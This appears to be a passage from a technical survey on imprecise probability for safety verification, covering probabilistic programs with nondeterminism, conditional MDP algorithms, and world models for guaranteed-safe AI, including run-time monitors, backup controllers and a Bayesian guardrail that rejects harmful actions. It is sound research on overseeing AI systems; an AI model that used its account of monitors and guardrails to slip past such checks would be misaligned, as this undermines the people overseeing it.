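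3. When the average is far enough outside the ellipsoid, given the number of rounds played, enlarge the ellipsoid to take account of it and return to step 1.

When outcomes show that the learner was too optimistic about an arm, the ellipsoid grows. Otherwise, the arm's rewards are about as high as the learner expected, so the learner doesn't need to find out what else the adversary could have done. Each enlargement at least doubles a certain determinant, so there are only about log T enlargements. With a penalty of strength λ, each period between enlargements adds about λ to the regret, and each round adds a further 1/λ. The total regret is about λ log T + T/λ, which is roughly √T when λ = √T.

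A simpler version plays every arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking the average, and has regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for regret of order √T. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves and report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used their notes to improve it to √T.

No learner can improve on √T regret in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already have regret of at least that order. Some small changes to the model make the problem NP-hard, which rules out efficient learning under standard assumptions about computation. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. That is a serious restriction, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The problem is also NP-hard if the arms form a general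 polytope, or if the equations contain products of the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis.

Finding the best arm in these cases is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known, so the difficulty does not come from learning. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy, but learning to choose well without knowing the hypothesis is still computationally hard.

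## Inference for programs with nondeterminism and observations

Inference means computing the probability of a result given everything the program observes. To bound the worst case, a tool has to find the largest such probability over all schedulers. The usual backward calculation, which picks the best action at each point separately, can fail because observations discard runs, and a nondeterministic choice can affect how many they discard.

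### A locally worse choice that wins

Gürtler and Kaminski demonstrate the problem with a program equivalent to this one:

```
if flip(0.5):
    result = flip(0.75)
elif nflip():
    observe(flip(0.5));   result = flip(0.5)
else:
    observe(flip(0.05));  result = flip(0.05)
```

The task is to find the largest probability that `result` is true. Each observation is independent of the result that follows it, so the `elif` branch alone gives 1/2 and the `else` branch alone gives 1/20. In the whole program, however, choosing the `elif` branch gives a lower probability than choosing the `else` branch.

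| Scheduler's choice | Observations pass and result is true | Observations pass | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `elif` branch | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| `else` branch | 0.37625 | 0.525 | 301/420, about 0.717 |

The first branch succeeds with probability 0.75, more than either alternative. The scheduler therefore does best by choosing the `else` branch, which discards most of the other runs because its observation fails 95% of the time. If the first branch succeeded with probability 0.55, the `elif` branch would be the better choice, giving an overall success probability of 0.533, against 0.526 for `else`. The two choices are equally good when the first branch succeeds with probability 0.575. The best choice thus depends on a probability in a different part of the program.

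If `result` stood for harm, a verifier that worked part by part would report a maximum of 0.667, which is unsafe because the true maximum is 0.717.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

An expectation transformer, such as McIver and Morgan's weakest-preexpectation calculus, works backwards through a program with one rule for each kind of statement. Each rule uses only the values of the statement's parts. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jansen, Kaminski and colleagues, 2015; journal version by Olmedo and colleagues, 2018) proves that no transformer defined this way can handle both observations and nondeterministic choice.

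In the example above, a rule for nondeterministic choice would have to pick between the `elif` and `else` branches using only information about those two branches. The right pick is `else` when the first branch succeeds with probability 0.75 and `elif` when that probability is 0.55, so any fixed pick is wrong for one of the two programs.

Without nondeterministic choice, two transformers are enough to compute a conditional expectation. One computes the expected payoff, counting discarded runs as zero, and the other computes the probability that all observations pass. The conditional expectation is the first divided by the second. With nondeterministic choice, both numbers have to come from the same scheduler. In the example, dividing the largest numerator, 0.5, by the smallest denominator, 0.525, gives 0.952, which is a valid upper bound, but every scheduler's conditional expectation is well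 below it.

The theorem still allows some ways of building a program's meaning from its parts. Gürtler and Kaminski's semantics gives each part a convex set of distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than one. The missing probability is that of a failed observation, and the semantics rescales them only at the end, for the whole program. This works because the set keeps both branches until the rest of the program is known. However, the sets can become very large.

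A scheduler can also make an observation impossible. In an example from Jansen and colleagues, x is 2 with probability 3/4, and otherwise the scheduler sets it to 5 or 2. The program then observes that x is greater than 3. If the scheduler picks 5, the expected value of x is 5. If it picks 2, every run fails the observation and the quotient is 0/0. noDice counts this case as 0, while Imp discards it. The convention does not affect a maximum probability, but counting 0/0 as 0 can make a minimum too low.

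### Conditional probabilities in an MDP

Tools usually turn the problem into a question about an MDP with goal states G and evidence states E. They ask for the largest probability that a run reaches G, given that it reaches E. Baier and colleagues (2014) solved this by sending every run that can no longer reach E back to the start. The construction imitates a simulation that throws away failed runs and tries again. In the example, a run fails with probability 0.25 if the scheduler uses the `elif` branch and 0.475 if it uses the `else` branch, so the answer h satisfies

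h = max(0.5 + 0.25h, 0.37625 + 0.475h).

The solution is 301/420, as before.

The resets create loops even in programs without loops, and these loops are slow to analyse if the evidence is rare. If every run has a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying the evidence, value iteration needs about 4.6 million passes through the program to get within 1% of the answer.

Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid the loops. They fix a threshold λ and test whether any scheduler can exceed it. For a scheduler that reaches E with positive probability,

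P(G given E) > λ exactly when P(G and E) − λP(E) > 0.

The second inequality concerns an ordinary expected payoff. The payoff of a run is 1 − λ if it reaches both G and E, −λ if it reaches only E, and 0 if it misses E. One backward calculation finds the largest expected payoff, V(λ), whose sign determines the result of the test. The equation V(λ) = 0 is the generalised Bayes rule for an upper probability.

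Here is the test for the example with λ = 0.7.

1. The `elif` branch is worth 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.1.
2. The `else` branch is worth 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.7) = −0.0325, so the scheduler prefers it.
3. The first branch is worth 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05.
4. The first flip gives V(0.7) = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × (−0.0325) = 0.00875.

This is positive, so the maximum is above 0.7. For λ = 0.72 the same calculation gives −0.00175, so the maximum is below 0.72. Local choices are correct again because λ provides the missing information about the rest of the program.

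Each test halves the remaining interval, so 20 tests narrow it to about one millionth of the whole range. The upper end is a valid bound at every stage. In an MDP without cycles, each test takes time proportional to the MDP's size, however rare the evidence is. Češka and colleagues report speed-ups of up to several orders of magnitude over the reset method. They also show how to find the exact answer, which is a fraction of limited length.

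A scheduler that never reaches E has an expected payoff of 0 for every λ, which could hide the negative values of all the other schedulers. Češka and colleagues therefore first transform the MDP so that every remaining scheduler reaches E with positive probability.

### When the scheduler needs memory

A scheduler that maximises a conditional probability may need to remember whether it has already reached E or G. Suppose an operator at a control panel has two buttons. One sounds an alarm and returns him to the panel. The other causes an accident with probability 1/2 and otherwise shuts the plant down. To maximise the probability of an accident given that the alarm sounds, he presses the first button once and then the second, which gives a conditional probability of 1/2. Without memory or randomisation, he always presses the same button, so either the accident never happens or the alarm never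 sounds.

Remembering which of the two sets a run has reached is enough for probabilities, but not for costs that build up along a run. Suppose a repair takes one hour or nine hours with equal probability, and the engineer then decides whether to report it. The engineer can raise the average length of reported repairs to nine hours by reporting only the long ones, but must remember how long each repair took. Without that memory, the average is five hours. Češka and colleagues note that comparing a conditional expected cost with a threshold is PSPACE-complete even in MDPs without cycles, whereas the same test for probabilities takes linear time.

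### How noDice analyses a program

noDice, Gürtler and Kaminski's tool, uses the bisection method. To keep the MDP small, it first compiles the program into a decision diagram. Consider an alarm of unknown reliability:

```
leak  = flip(0.1)
alarm = nflip()
observe(alarm)
```

The question is how likely a leak can be, given that the alarm sounded.

1. noDice translates the program into two Boolean formulas, one for the result (`leak`) and one for the observations (`alarm`). It also stores the flips in program order, with the probability 0.1 for `leak` and a mark that `alarm` has no probability.
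2. It combines the formulas into a decision diagram. Each node tests one variable, and each path ends in true, false or "rejected". noDice deletes nodes whose two exits lead to the same place and merges identical parts.
3. It turns the diagram into an MDP. A node for a random flip becomes a state with the flip's probabilities, and a node for a nondeterministic choice becomes a state with two actions.
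4. Bisection finds the largest probability of ending in true, given that the run is not rejected.

A scheduler without memory is enough in this MDP, because each final state shows both the result and whether the observations passed.

The answer for the alarm is 1, since the scheduler can choose to sound the alarm only when there is a leak. With a named choice, as in Imp, the alarm could not depend on the leak, and the answer would be exactly 0.1. Alarms are supposed to respond to leaks, so a single name would be the wrong model.

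The order in which a diagram tests its variables can determine whether its size is linear or exponential. Tools for purely random programs can search for a good order, but noDice has to keep the program's order. Moving `alarm` above `leak` would hide the leak from the scheduler and change the answer.

### Benchmarks

This procedure produced the figure of about 3.6% for the vehicle on the runway. Gürtler and Kaminski also tested larger versions, with up to 45 positions, 45 sensor readings and a vehicle that can move two places at a time. They compared noDice with Storm, an established model checker, by translating each program directly into an MDP and running Storm on it. The table gives the largest version of each program, except for the logic puzzle, where it gives the version with half the variables chosen nondeterministically.

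| Program | States, direct translation | States, noDice | Time, noDice | Time, Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway | 1.0 million | 2,200 | 1.5 s | 8.7 s |
| Coupon collector, unknown bowl | 4.8 million | 39,000 | 7.4 s | 25.9 s |
| Medical network (Hepar2) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,000 | 0.3 s | 23.9 s |
| Logic puzzle (3SAT) | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 23,000 | 19.6 s | over 20 min |
| Packet network | 60,000 | 40,000 | 67 s | 0.08 s |
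| Fair exchange protocol | 500,000 | 2,000 | 234 s | 0.3 s |

In the coupon program, a collector repeatedly draws two coupons from one of three bowls, and an observation requires the two to differ. Only the runway and coupon programs needed conditional probabilities. On the largest of these, noDice was about three to seven times as fast as Storm. The largest speed differences, some favoring noDice and others Storm, came from programs that did not test nondeterminism and conditioning together.

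noDice spends nearly all of its time building the diagram. In the logic puzzle, as the share of nondeterministic variables rose from 0% to 100%, the final MDP grew from 8 states to 47,000, but the total time stayed between 19.5 and 19.7 seconds. noDice tends to be faster than Storm when a program has many variables with a regular structure, while Storm is faster when a few variables describe the whole state, such as the two in the packet network.

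### Unknown weights in Imp

Liell-Cock and Staton's language Imp also compiles programs to decision diagrams. A random flip with probability p becomes a variable with weights p for true and 1 − p for false. A named unknown becomes the same kind of variable, but its weights stay unset until inference. Once they are set, one pass from the leaves of the diagram to the root gives a probability, because each node's value is the weighted sum of its children's values.

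For the robot that crosses a road in two moves, let u and v be the weights of the two unknowns. The robot reaches the far side with probability (0.6 + 0.3u)(0.6 + 0.3v). If one weight is fixed, this probability is linear in the other, so the extremes occur where each weight is 0 or 1. Checking these four settings gives the bounds found earlier, 0.36 and 0.81.

Once a setting is fixed, the program is an ordinary probabilistic program, so observations need no special treatment. For each setting, Imp computes a numerator and a denominator and divides them. In the two-child problem, the two settings give 0 and 1/2, the ends of the interval [0, 1/2] found earlier. In the example where the locally worse branch is better overall, the two settings give 2/3 and 301/420.

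The number of settings doubles with each unknown, so 20 unknowns have more than a million. Imp offers two faster methods.

| Method | Valid upper bound | Exact | Passes for k unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | yes | yes | 2^k |
| Gradient search | no | only if it finds the best setting | a fixed limit |
| Interval arithmetic | yes | often not | one |

Gradient search starts with every unknown weight at 1/2 and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that raises or lowers the result. Imp finds this direction while computing the result, by attaching derivatives to each number. Any value the search finds is achievable, so its maximum may be too low but never too high. For example, a program might check whether two separate unknowns match. When both weights are 1/2, changing either one alone has no effect, so the search reports 1/2 although the true maximum is 1. Random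 starting points usually help, but they do not guarantee that the search finds the true maximum or minimum.

Liell-Cock and Staton apply gradient search to the robot that can also move backwards. A robot that ends on the far side scores 10, and one that ends in the middle of the road scores −10. They report a lowest expected score of 4.5, but the program they print allows a lower one. In that program, the robot may move forwards with probability 0.5 each time and never move backwards. It then reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and ends in the middle with probability 0.5, for an expected score of −2.5. With only 16 settings, they could easily have checked their result by exact enumeration.

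Interval arithmetic gives both weights of an unknown the range [0, 1] and carries lower and upper bounds through the diagram. It doesn't require the two weights to add up to 1, or an unknown to have the same value everywhere it appears. For the shared program that returns red, green or blue, it bounds the probabilities of green and blue between 0 and 1/2 but doesn't keep them equal. This widens the expected score from [0, 0] to [−5, 5], the range for the separate program.

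The loss is worse for the robot. Each move succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9, but treating the two weights as unrelated gives an upper bound of 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 for one move and 2.25 for both. A verifier could instead take the larger of the two values below each unknown, which gives the correct bound of 0.81 in a single pass. This method always gives a valid upper bound, because it corresponds to an adversary who can see every variable higher in the diagram. Moving all the unknowns to the top would make the bound exact for named choices, but could make the diagram much larger.

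Liell-Cock and Staton time the three methods on Ellsberg urns with 2 to 15 colours. Exact enumeration has to try 8,192 settings for 15 colours, while the running time of the other two methods grows polynomially. Gradient search was accurate only up to nine colours.

Češka and colleagues also handle large numbers of settings, by treating them as a family of Markov chains. They first analyse a single MDP in which the scheduler may switch settings during a run. The MDP's maximum is an upper bound for the whole family. If the bound is too high, they split the family and analyse the parts. This lets them bound conditional probabilities for millions of chains without checking each one. The method can be used, for example, to test whether an observer could guess a cipher's secret input from any possible evidence.

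### Logic programs with several answer sets

Credal sets also arise in probabilistic logic programming, where a program consists of random facts and rules. Rules that contain "not" can allow several consistent sets of conclusions, called answer sets. For example:

```
0.2 :: snow.
bike :- not snow, not bus.
bus  :- not bike.
```

It snows with probability 0.2. The commuter cycles if it is not snowing and she does not take the bus, and takes the bus if she does not cycle. When it snows, she takes the bus in the only answer set. When it does not snow, there are two answer sets, one in which she cycles and one in which she takes the bus, and the program does not specify how likely each one is.

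Under the credal semantics that Mauá and Cozman have studied, the program denotes the set of all distributions obtained by dividing the probability of each random outcome among its answer sets. The lower probability of an event is the total probability of the outcomes for which it holds in all answer sets, and the upper probability is the total for which it holds in at least one. The commuter therefore takes the bus with probability between 0.2 and 1. Bueno and colleagues used this approach in 2017 to describe MDPs with imprecise transition probabilities. The semantics requires every random outcome to have at least one answer set, but a rule such as "a if not a" can leave an outcome with none.

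Conditioning is easier here than in noDice, because all the random facts come before the nondeterministic choice. To maximise the probability of A given B, an adversary considers each random outcome separately. It picks an answer set with both A and B if there is one, otherwise one without B, and only as a last resort one with B but not A. No choice affects another, so the upper conditional probability is

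upper(A and B) / (upper(A and B) + lower(B and not A)).

Swapping "upper" and "lower" gives the lower conditional probability. The upper probability of snow given that the commuter takes the bus is 0.2/(0.2 + 0) = 1, and the lower probability is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2.

### How hard exact bounds are

Liell-Cock and Staton cite a 2018 result by Mauá and Cozman that computing tight bounds is #P-hard in general, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The problem is #P-hard even without unknown choices, because if each variable of a formula is a fair coin flip, the probability that the formula is true is the number of solutions divided by the number of assignments. How much difficulty nondeterminism adds depends on where the unknown choices occur in the program.

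The table is about deciding whether the maximum probability exceeds a given threshold. The programs have only yes-or-no variables and no loops, and their function calls are fully expanded.

| Order of the choices | Example | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices only | ordinary probabilistic program | PP |
| Unknown choices first | Imp | NP with a PP oracle |
| Random choices first | the commuter's logic program | PP with an NP oracle |
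| Any order | noDice | PSPACE |

PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all possibilities satisfy a condition. An oracle is an imagined subroutine that solves any problem in the named class in one step. If the unknowns come first, a solver has to find one setting of them and then count random outcomes, but if the random choices come first, it has to count the outcomes for which some suitable choice exists. If the two kinds of choice alternate, the solver has to alternate between searching and counting.

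These results describe the worst case, which decision diagrams avoid when the parts of a program interact through only a few variables. In the runway example, the vehicle's current position contains everything relevant about the past, so each time step adds only one layer to the diagram.

### Loops, large data and continuous quantities

noDice and Imp handle only programs with finitely many outcomes. Neither supports continuous distributions or unbounded numbers, and both require a fixed limit on the number of times a loop runs. A modeller can divide a continuous quantity into cells, but then has to account for the error, for example with an interval MDP. If a loop runs indefinitely but has finitely many states, the modeller can build the MDP directly and apply the reset or bisection method.

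Loops can also make conditioning meaningless. Jansen and colleagues give this example:

```
x = 1
while x == 1:
    x = flip(1/2)
    observe(x == 1)
```

The only run that passes every observation is the one in which the coin always lands on 1 (true). That run never ends and has probability zero, so no conditional probability exists.

Some newer decision-diagram tools can handle loops and unbounded data. In *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*, Basgöze, Batz and colleagues (2026) let each node test a condition such as "the first entry of the array is positive" instead of a single yes-or-no variable, and the ends of the diagram contain formulas instead of fixed values. In one example, a program goes through an array of N numbers, flips a fair coin for each positive entry, and sets x to 0 if the coin lands heads. The expected final value of x depends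 only on how many entries are positive. Listing every case for ten entries takes 1,024 lines, but the diagram needs 66 nodes because it merges cases with the same count.

The tool also uses an automatic solver to remove paths whose conditions contradict each other. In a program with two counters, this reduced a diagram from 1.9 million nodes to 1,723. Basgöze and colleagues verified a network protocol with 25 participants and programs with hundreds of array entries, while earlier tools managed 5 participants and 5 entries.

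Their verifier supports conditioning or nondeterministic choice, but not both in the same program. It computes conditional expectations by dividing one expected value by another, which the impossibility theorem rules out when there is a scheduler. Fixing a threshold λ would remove the division but introduce negative payoffs, which the standard theory of loops does not allow.

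## Modelling people, attackers and missing knowledge for a verifier

A tool such as noDice finds the worst case within a model, but the modeller has to decide what people and attackers can do in that model. For a vehicle passing a pedestrian crossing, this decision can change the bound on harm by a factor of 50.

### What guaranteed safe AI asks of a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof or bound, relative to the world model, that other people can audit.

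In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the system's observation. The set may contain a single distribution or be a credal set. This is a robust MDP in which the controller receives observations instead of the state. A modeller can also treat uncertainty about the model in a Bayesian way, by assigning probabilities to several competing world models.

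The definition also requires the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overapproximate these effects, which means allowing everything that can really happen and possibly more. The real world is then a refinement of the model, so an upper bound on harm in the model also holds in the world.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a highly accurate and interpretable model of human behaviour, because such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may be random, and the verifier checks the specification for every combination. Other parts of the model, such as its description of sensors, can be stricter.

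### What the Safeguarded AI programme funds

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports work on this proposal with a £59m programme. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) called for a theory that holds Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty "within one monad". The current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still aims for one framework for both and includes imprecise probabilistic models among the systems that verification should reach. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists funded theory teams under Staton, Zanasi, Kosoy and Bonchi, whose work on named choices, string diagrams, infra-Bayesianism and weak distributive laws is directly relevant to this goal.

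Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Each unknown, such as the weather, appears both in the case where the AI acts and in the case where it doesn't. If an unknown could take different values in the two cases, a change in the weather might count as harm done by the AI, so the framework needs something like named choices to keep the values the same.

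ARIA had set aside £18m for training specialised AI systems, but moved the money to the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he now expects mainstream AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency also dropped a planned call for applications that combine software with physical processes, although existing projects of this kind will run to completion. The applications strand now concentrates on cybersecurity.

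ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, offers £20m for three to six teams that build verified software and one that attacks it. The attacker can act only by sending data over a network or a bus, but can send any data. The bound can still be useful despite this freedom. Suppose a firewall must drop every packet longer than 1,500 bytes. If someone proves that the code does so for all inputs, the probability that a longer packet gets through is 0. The verifier doesn't need to predict the attacker's behaviour, because the code's response to each input is known exactly.

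However, the limit on the attacker is an assumption. ARIA's scope excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels such as response times. ARIA cites an estimate that attacks within this scope account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. It funds the attacking team partly because a threat model may omit real routes of attack, and no proof based on that model would reveal them.

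### One crossing, four models

A vehicle takes three seconds to pass a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting. In each second, its brakes have an independent 0.01 chance of a fault. The pedestrian steps out at most once, and harm occurs if they step out in the same second as a fault. The fault probability is much higher than for real brakes, to keep the numbers readable.

```
stepped = false
harm    = false
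repeat 3 times:
    fault = flip(0.01)
    step  = wants_to_step and not stepped
    if step: stepped = true
    if step and fault: harm = true
```

The four models differ only in how they settle `wants_to_step`. The last column assumes 100 separate passes, each with a new pedestrian.

| Model of the pedestrian | Largest probability of harm in one pass | In 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps out at a fitted rate of 0.02 a second | 0.0006 | 5.7% |
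| Steps out at an unknown rate between 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.0014 | 13% |
| Chooses freely but cannot see faults | 0.010 | 63% |
| Chooses freely and sees faults | 0.030 | 95% |

With the fitted rate, the pedestrian steps out at some point with probability 1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588. The chance of a fault in that second is 0.01, so the probability of harm is 0.000588. In the second model the worst rate is 0.05, so the probability of harm is 0.01 × (1 − 0.95³) = 0.0014.

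A pedestrian who chooses freely without seeing faults can make sure they step out, but the chance of a fault is 0.01 whichever second they choose. Seeing the faults of earlier seconds would not help, because the faults are independent. A pedestrian who sees the current fault can wait for one and then step out. This fails only if all three seconds pass without a fault, so the probability of stepping out during a fault is 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.0297.

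### What evidence would justify each model

The fitted rate requires observations of many pedestrians at similar crossings, and a reason to expect the same behaviour after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of how that expectation can fail. A million safe test miles suggest a low accident rate for a self-driving car, but other drivers may become more aggressive towards such cars once they get used to them. The fitted model also assumes that pedestrians stepping out is independent of brake faults. A downpour could violate this assumption by wetting the brakes and making people run for shelter.

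An interval of rates allows for sampling error and for differences between places. If people stepped out in 2% of observed seconds, we would need about 2,900 independent observations to put the upper end at 0.05 with 99% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality. The interval also has to hold during a fault. Suppose the pedestrian can see faults, but the rate stays between 0.01 and 0.05 whether or not there is one. The worst case is then a rate of 0.05 during a fault and 0.01 otherwise, and the probability of harm rises only from 0.00143 to 0.00148. With this limit on the rate during a fault, whether people notice the fault hardly affects the probability of harm.

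Assuming free choice without sight of faults requires evidence about the vehicle instead of the people. Engineers would have to show that a fault produces no light, sound or change of motion before the pedestrian steps out, and that nothing else causes both events. The bound also depends heavily on the limit of one step. If three pedestrians stepped out, one in each second, the bound would be 0.030 even if none of them could see a fault.

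A free choice that can depend on whether a fault has occurred is suitable for modelling a saboteur who can read the vehicle's diagnostic messages, or a case in which nobody has evidence about what people notice. This model still relies on the fault rate. An attacker who could also cause faults would raise the probability of harm to 1.

### Models of people in published work

Published models usually mix these treatments. For example, the drone study by Feng and colleagues uses fixed probabilities for the effects of fatigue, which have the same weakness as a fitted rate. The study's game version, however, leaves the operator's choice of roads free.

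Dalrymple and colleagues sketch models for robots that move among people. For a self-driving car, they list other road users, the weather, the shape of the road, and people's preferences and objectives as things to model. They expect these models to be mostly probabilistic rather than nondeterministic, with some parts learned from data and others written by experts. They mention that Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for describing driving scenarios, has had some success in practice.

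Their household robot example is less complete. The specification requires the robot to move safely around people and cause them no harm, but the world model covers only home layouts, the tasks and the robot's limits. A verifier could not check the requirement without a model of what the residents do. For instance, if a resident may fall in front of the robot at any moment, the guarantee depends on how quickly the robot can stop.

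Another approach treats the person as a partner. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an AI system play a game with the same reward function, which only the person knows, so the AI system has to learn the person's goals from what they do. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a guarantee in this setting depends on assumptions about how behaviour reflects preferences. Such a guarantee would not cover someone who acts carelessly or wants to mislead the system, though demonic choice includes both cases.

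### Bounds too wide to use

A critic could accept every calculation for the crossing and still reject the method, because a set of behaviours wide enough to be sure to include what people actually do may give a bound too loose to certify anything. When people can choose freely and see faults, the bound is 95% over 100 passes, which no regulator could use to tell a good vehicle from a bad one. Narrower sets give useful bounds, but they rely on a prediction about how people will behave, which nondeterminism was supposed to avoid.

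Excessive caution can also cause harm when every option carries some risk, because overstating the risk of one option can lead to choosing a more dangerous one. Suppose the vehicle could avoid the crossing by taking a detour with a known 0.002 probability of an accident. A verifier that lets the pedestrian choose freely, but without seeing faults, puts the crossing's risk at 0.010 and selects the detour. If pedestrians really step out at a rate of 0.02, the crossing's risk is 0.0006 and the detour is more than three times as dangerous. The bound for the detour is correct, but a more accurate model of pedestrians would have led to fewer accidents.

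Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related objection, that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. They give three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount.
- An AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans would pose a serious danger only in a world that is predictable enough to model.
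- Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

None of these replies shows that the bound will be low enough to use, and a guarantee that weakens appropriately may still become worthless. An AI system may also succeed by reacting to events as they happen, as a driver copes with pedestrians without predicting each one, but that ability doesn't give an auditor a model to inspect. The third reply is right about other approaches, but a developer who relies on testing can at least report a failure rate when the worst-case bound is close to 1.

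Dalrymple partly conceded the point in the original programme thesis by looking for early applications that scientists already understand in principle and whose behaviour is not dominated by sensitivity to initial conditions. Power grids and supply chains seemed more suitable than problems where the main difficulty is a lack of knowledge.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by improving the machine. Under the most pessimistic of the four models, brakes about 21 times as reliable would lower the bound from 0.030 to 0.0014, the same bound as the interval of rates gives with the original brakes. The verifier would then need no information about how often people step out. Similarly, a free attacker is acceptable in the firewall example because the code leaves no fault to exploit.

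### Narrowing the set with data

Data can reduce the set of possible behaviours if they cover the right situations. Suppose observations show that pedestrians step out at a rate between 0.01 and 0.05 when the brakes work, but nobody knows what they do during a fault. It is then still possible that a pedestrian always steps out during a fault. The upper bound falls only from 0.0297 to 0.0294, because the data rule out only pedestrians who never step out before a fault.

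If observers instead learn that the rate during a fault is at most 0.05, and know nothing about other times, the bound falls to 0.0015. Nearly all the benefit comes from data on seconds with faults, which make up 1% of the total. Collecting 2,900 such seconds would take about 80 hours of observation at a crossing where someone is always waiting. Engineers could stage faults to save time, but people might behave differently in a test.

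The same difficulty arises whenever harm occurs only under rare conditions. Records of ordinary operation contain little evidence of how an operator acts in an emergency, or how an attacker acts after finding a weakness.

### Limiting departures from a fitted model

A modeller can also keep the fitted model and bound how often it is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If a policy provably satisfies its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

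Suppose a pedestrian at the crossing departs from the fitted behaviour with probability at most 0.001 in each second. The probability of any departure in three seconds is then at most 0.003. If we count every departure as an accident and add the fitted model's accident probability of 0.0006, the probability of an accident is at most 0.0036.

A more detailed model gives a lower number. Suppose 0.3% of pedestrians can see faults and choose freely, and the others step out at the fitted rate. The probability of harm is then at most 0.003 × 0.0297 + 0.997 × 0.000588, or about 0.0007. This model still includes saboteurs but limits how often the vehicle meets one.

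The lower figure holds only if a fault does not turn ordinary pedestrians into unusual ones. The bound of 0.0036 also covers people who depart from the fitted model because they hear a fault, as long as departures stay within 0.001 per second. If everyone reacted to every fault, departures would occur in at least 1% of seconds, and the formula would again give about 0.030.

Small errors add up over long periods. With ε = 0.001 and one step per second, the guarantee for an hour is below 3%. A 99% guarantee for that hour would require an ε of at most about 2.8 in a million, and few models of human behaviour could support such a figure. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period and renewing its permission only after another check. This shortens each proof and lets engineers correct the model between periods, although the risks of successive periods still add up.

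### Checking the assumptions at run time

Ammann's thesis includes run-time monitoring, in which software checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the world model. If they are not, a trustworthy backup takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a moving self-driving car's controller would be unsafe, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. They would give the backup a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. At the crossing, the main controller could rely on the interval of rates, while a backup that drives at walking pace might be safe whatever pedestrians do.

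A monitor can detect a gradual change in behaviour. Suppose the model allows a rate of at most 0.05, and the monitor raises an alarm if people step out in more than 70 of 1,000 observed seconds. If the seconds are independent and the rate is exactly 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is below 1%. If the rate has risen to 0.10, the chance of missing the change is also below 1%. But the vehicle runs with an invalid guarantee until the monitor has enough observations.

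Monitoring a person's behaviour helps much less if they act normally until the harmful moment. If a saboteur steps out only during a fault, the first observation that contradicts the model is the accident. Monitoring the brakes works better against this threat. If a second braking system detects and corrects nine faults in ten, the bound on harm falls to about a tenth of its value in all four models.

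### A cautious Bayesian alternative

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assign a probability to every hypothesis. To judge whether an action is safe, they look for a hypothesis that is both plausible given the data and pessimistic about harm, rather than averaging over all the hypotheses. A guardrail can then reject any action for which this hypothesis predicts too much harm.

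The main result starts from a countable list of theories, each with a prior probability, and assumes that one of the theories is true. It does not require the observations to be independent.

1. As data arrive, the posterior probability of the true theory can fall, but its reciprocal does not increase on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory therefore never drops below δ times its prior.
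2. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Choose α below δ times the prior of the true theory. By step 1, the true theory then always stays on the shortlist, with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. The largest probability of harm that any theory on the shortlist gives is therefore an upper bound on the true probability.

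The bound holds at all times simultaneously, so a guardrail can check it before every action.

For the crossing, suppose there are only two theories. The "careful" theory has a prior probability of 0.9, and under it pedestrians step out at a rate of 0.02. The "careless" theory has a prior of 0.1 and a rate of 0.05. Observers see people step out in 2 of 100 seconds. The probability of the careless theory then falls from 0.1 to 0.032, and averaging over both theories gives a probability of harm of 0.0006.

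For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, since the true theory may have the smaller prior. With α = 0.004, the careless theory is still on the shortlist, and the bound is 0.0014. After 300 seconds with 6 steps, the careless theory's posterior is about 0.3%, so it is removed from the shortlist and the bound falls to 0.0006. With a fixed interval of rates, the bound would have stayed at 0.0014 until someone revised the interval.

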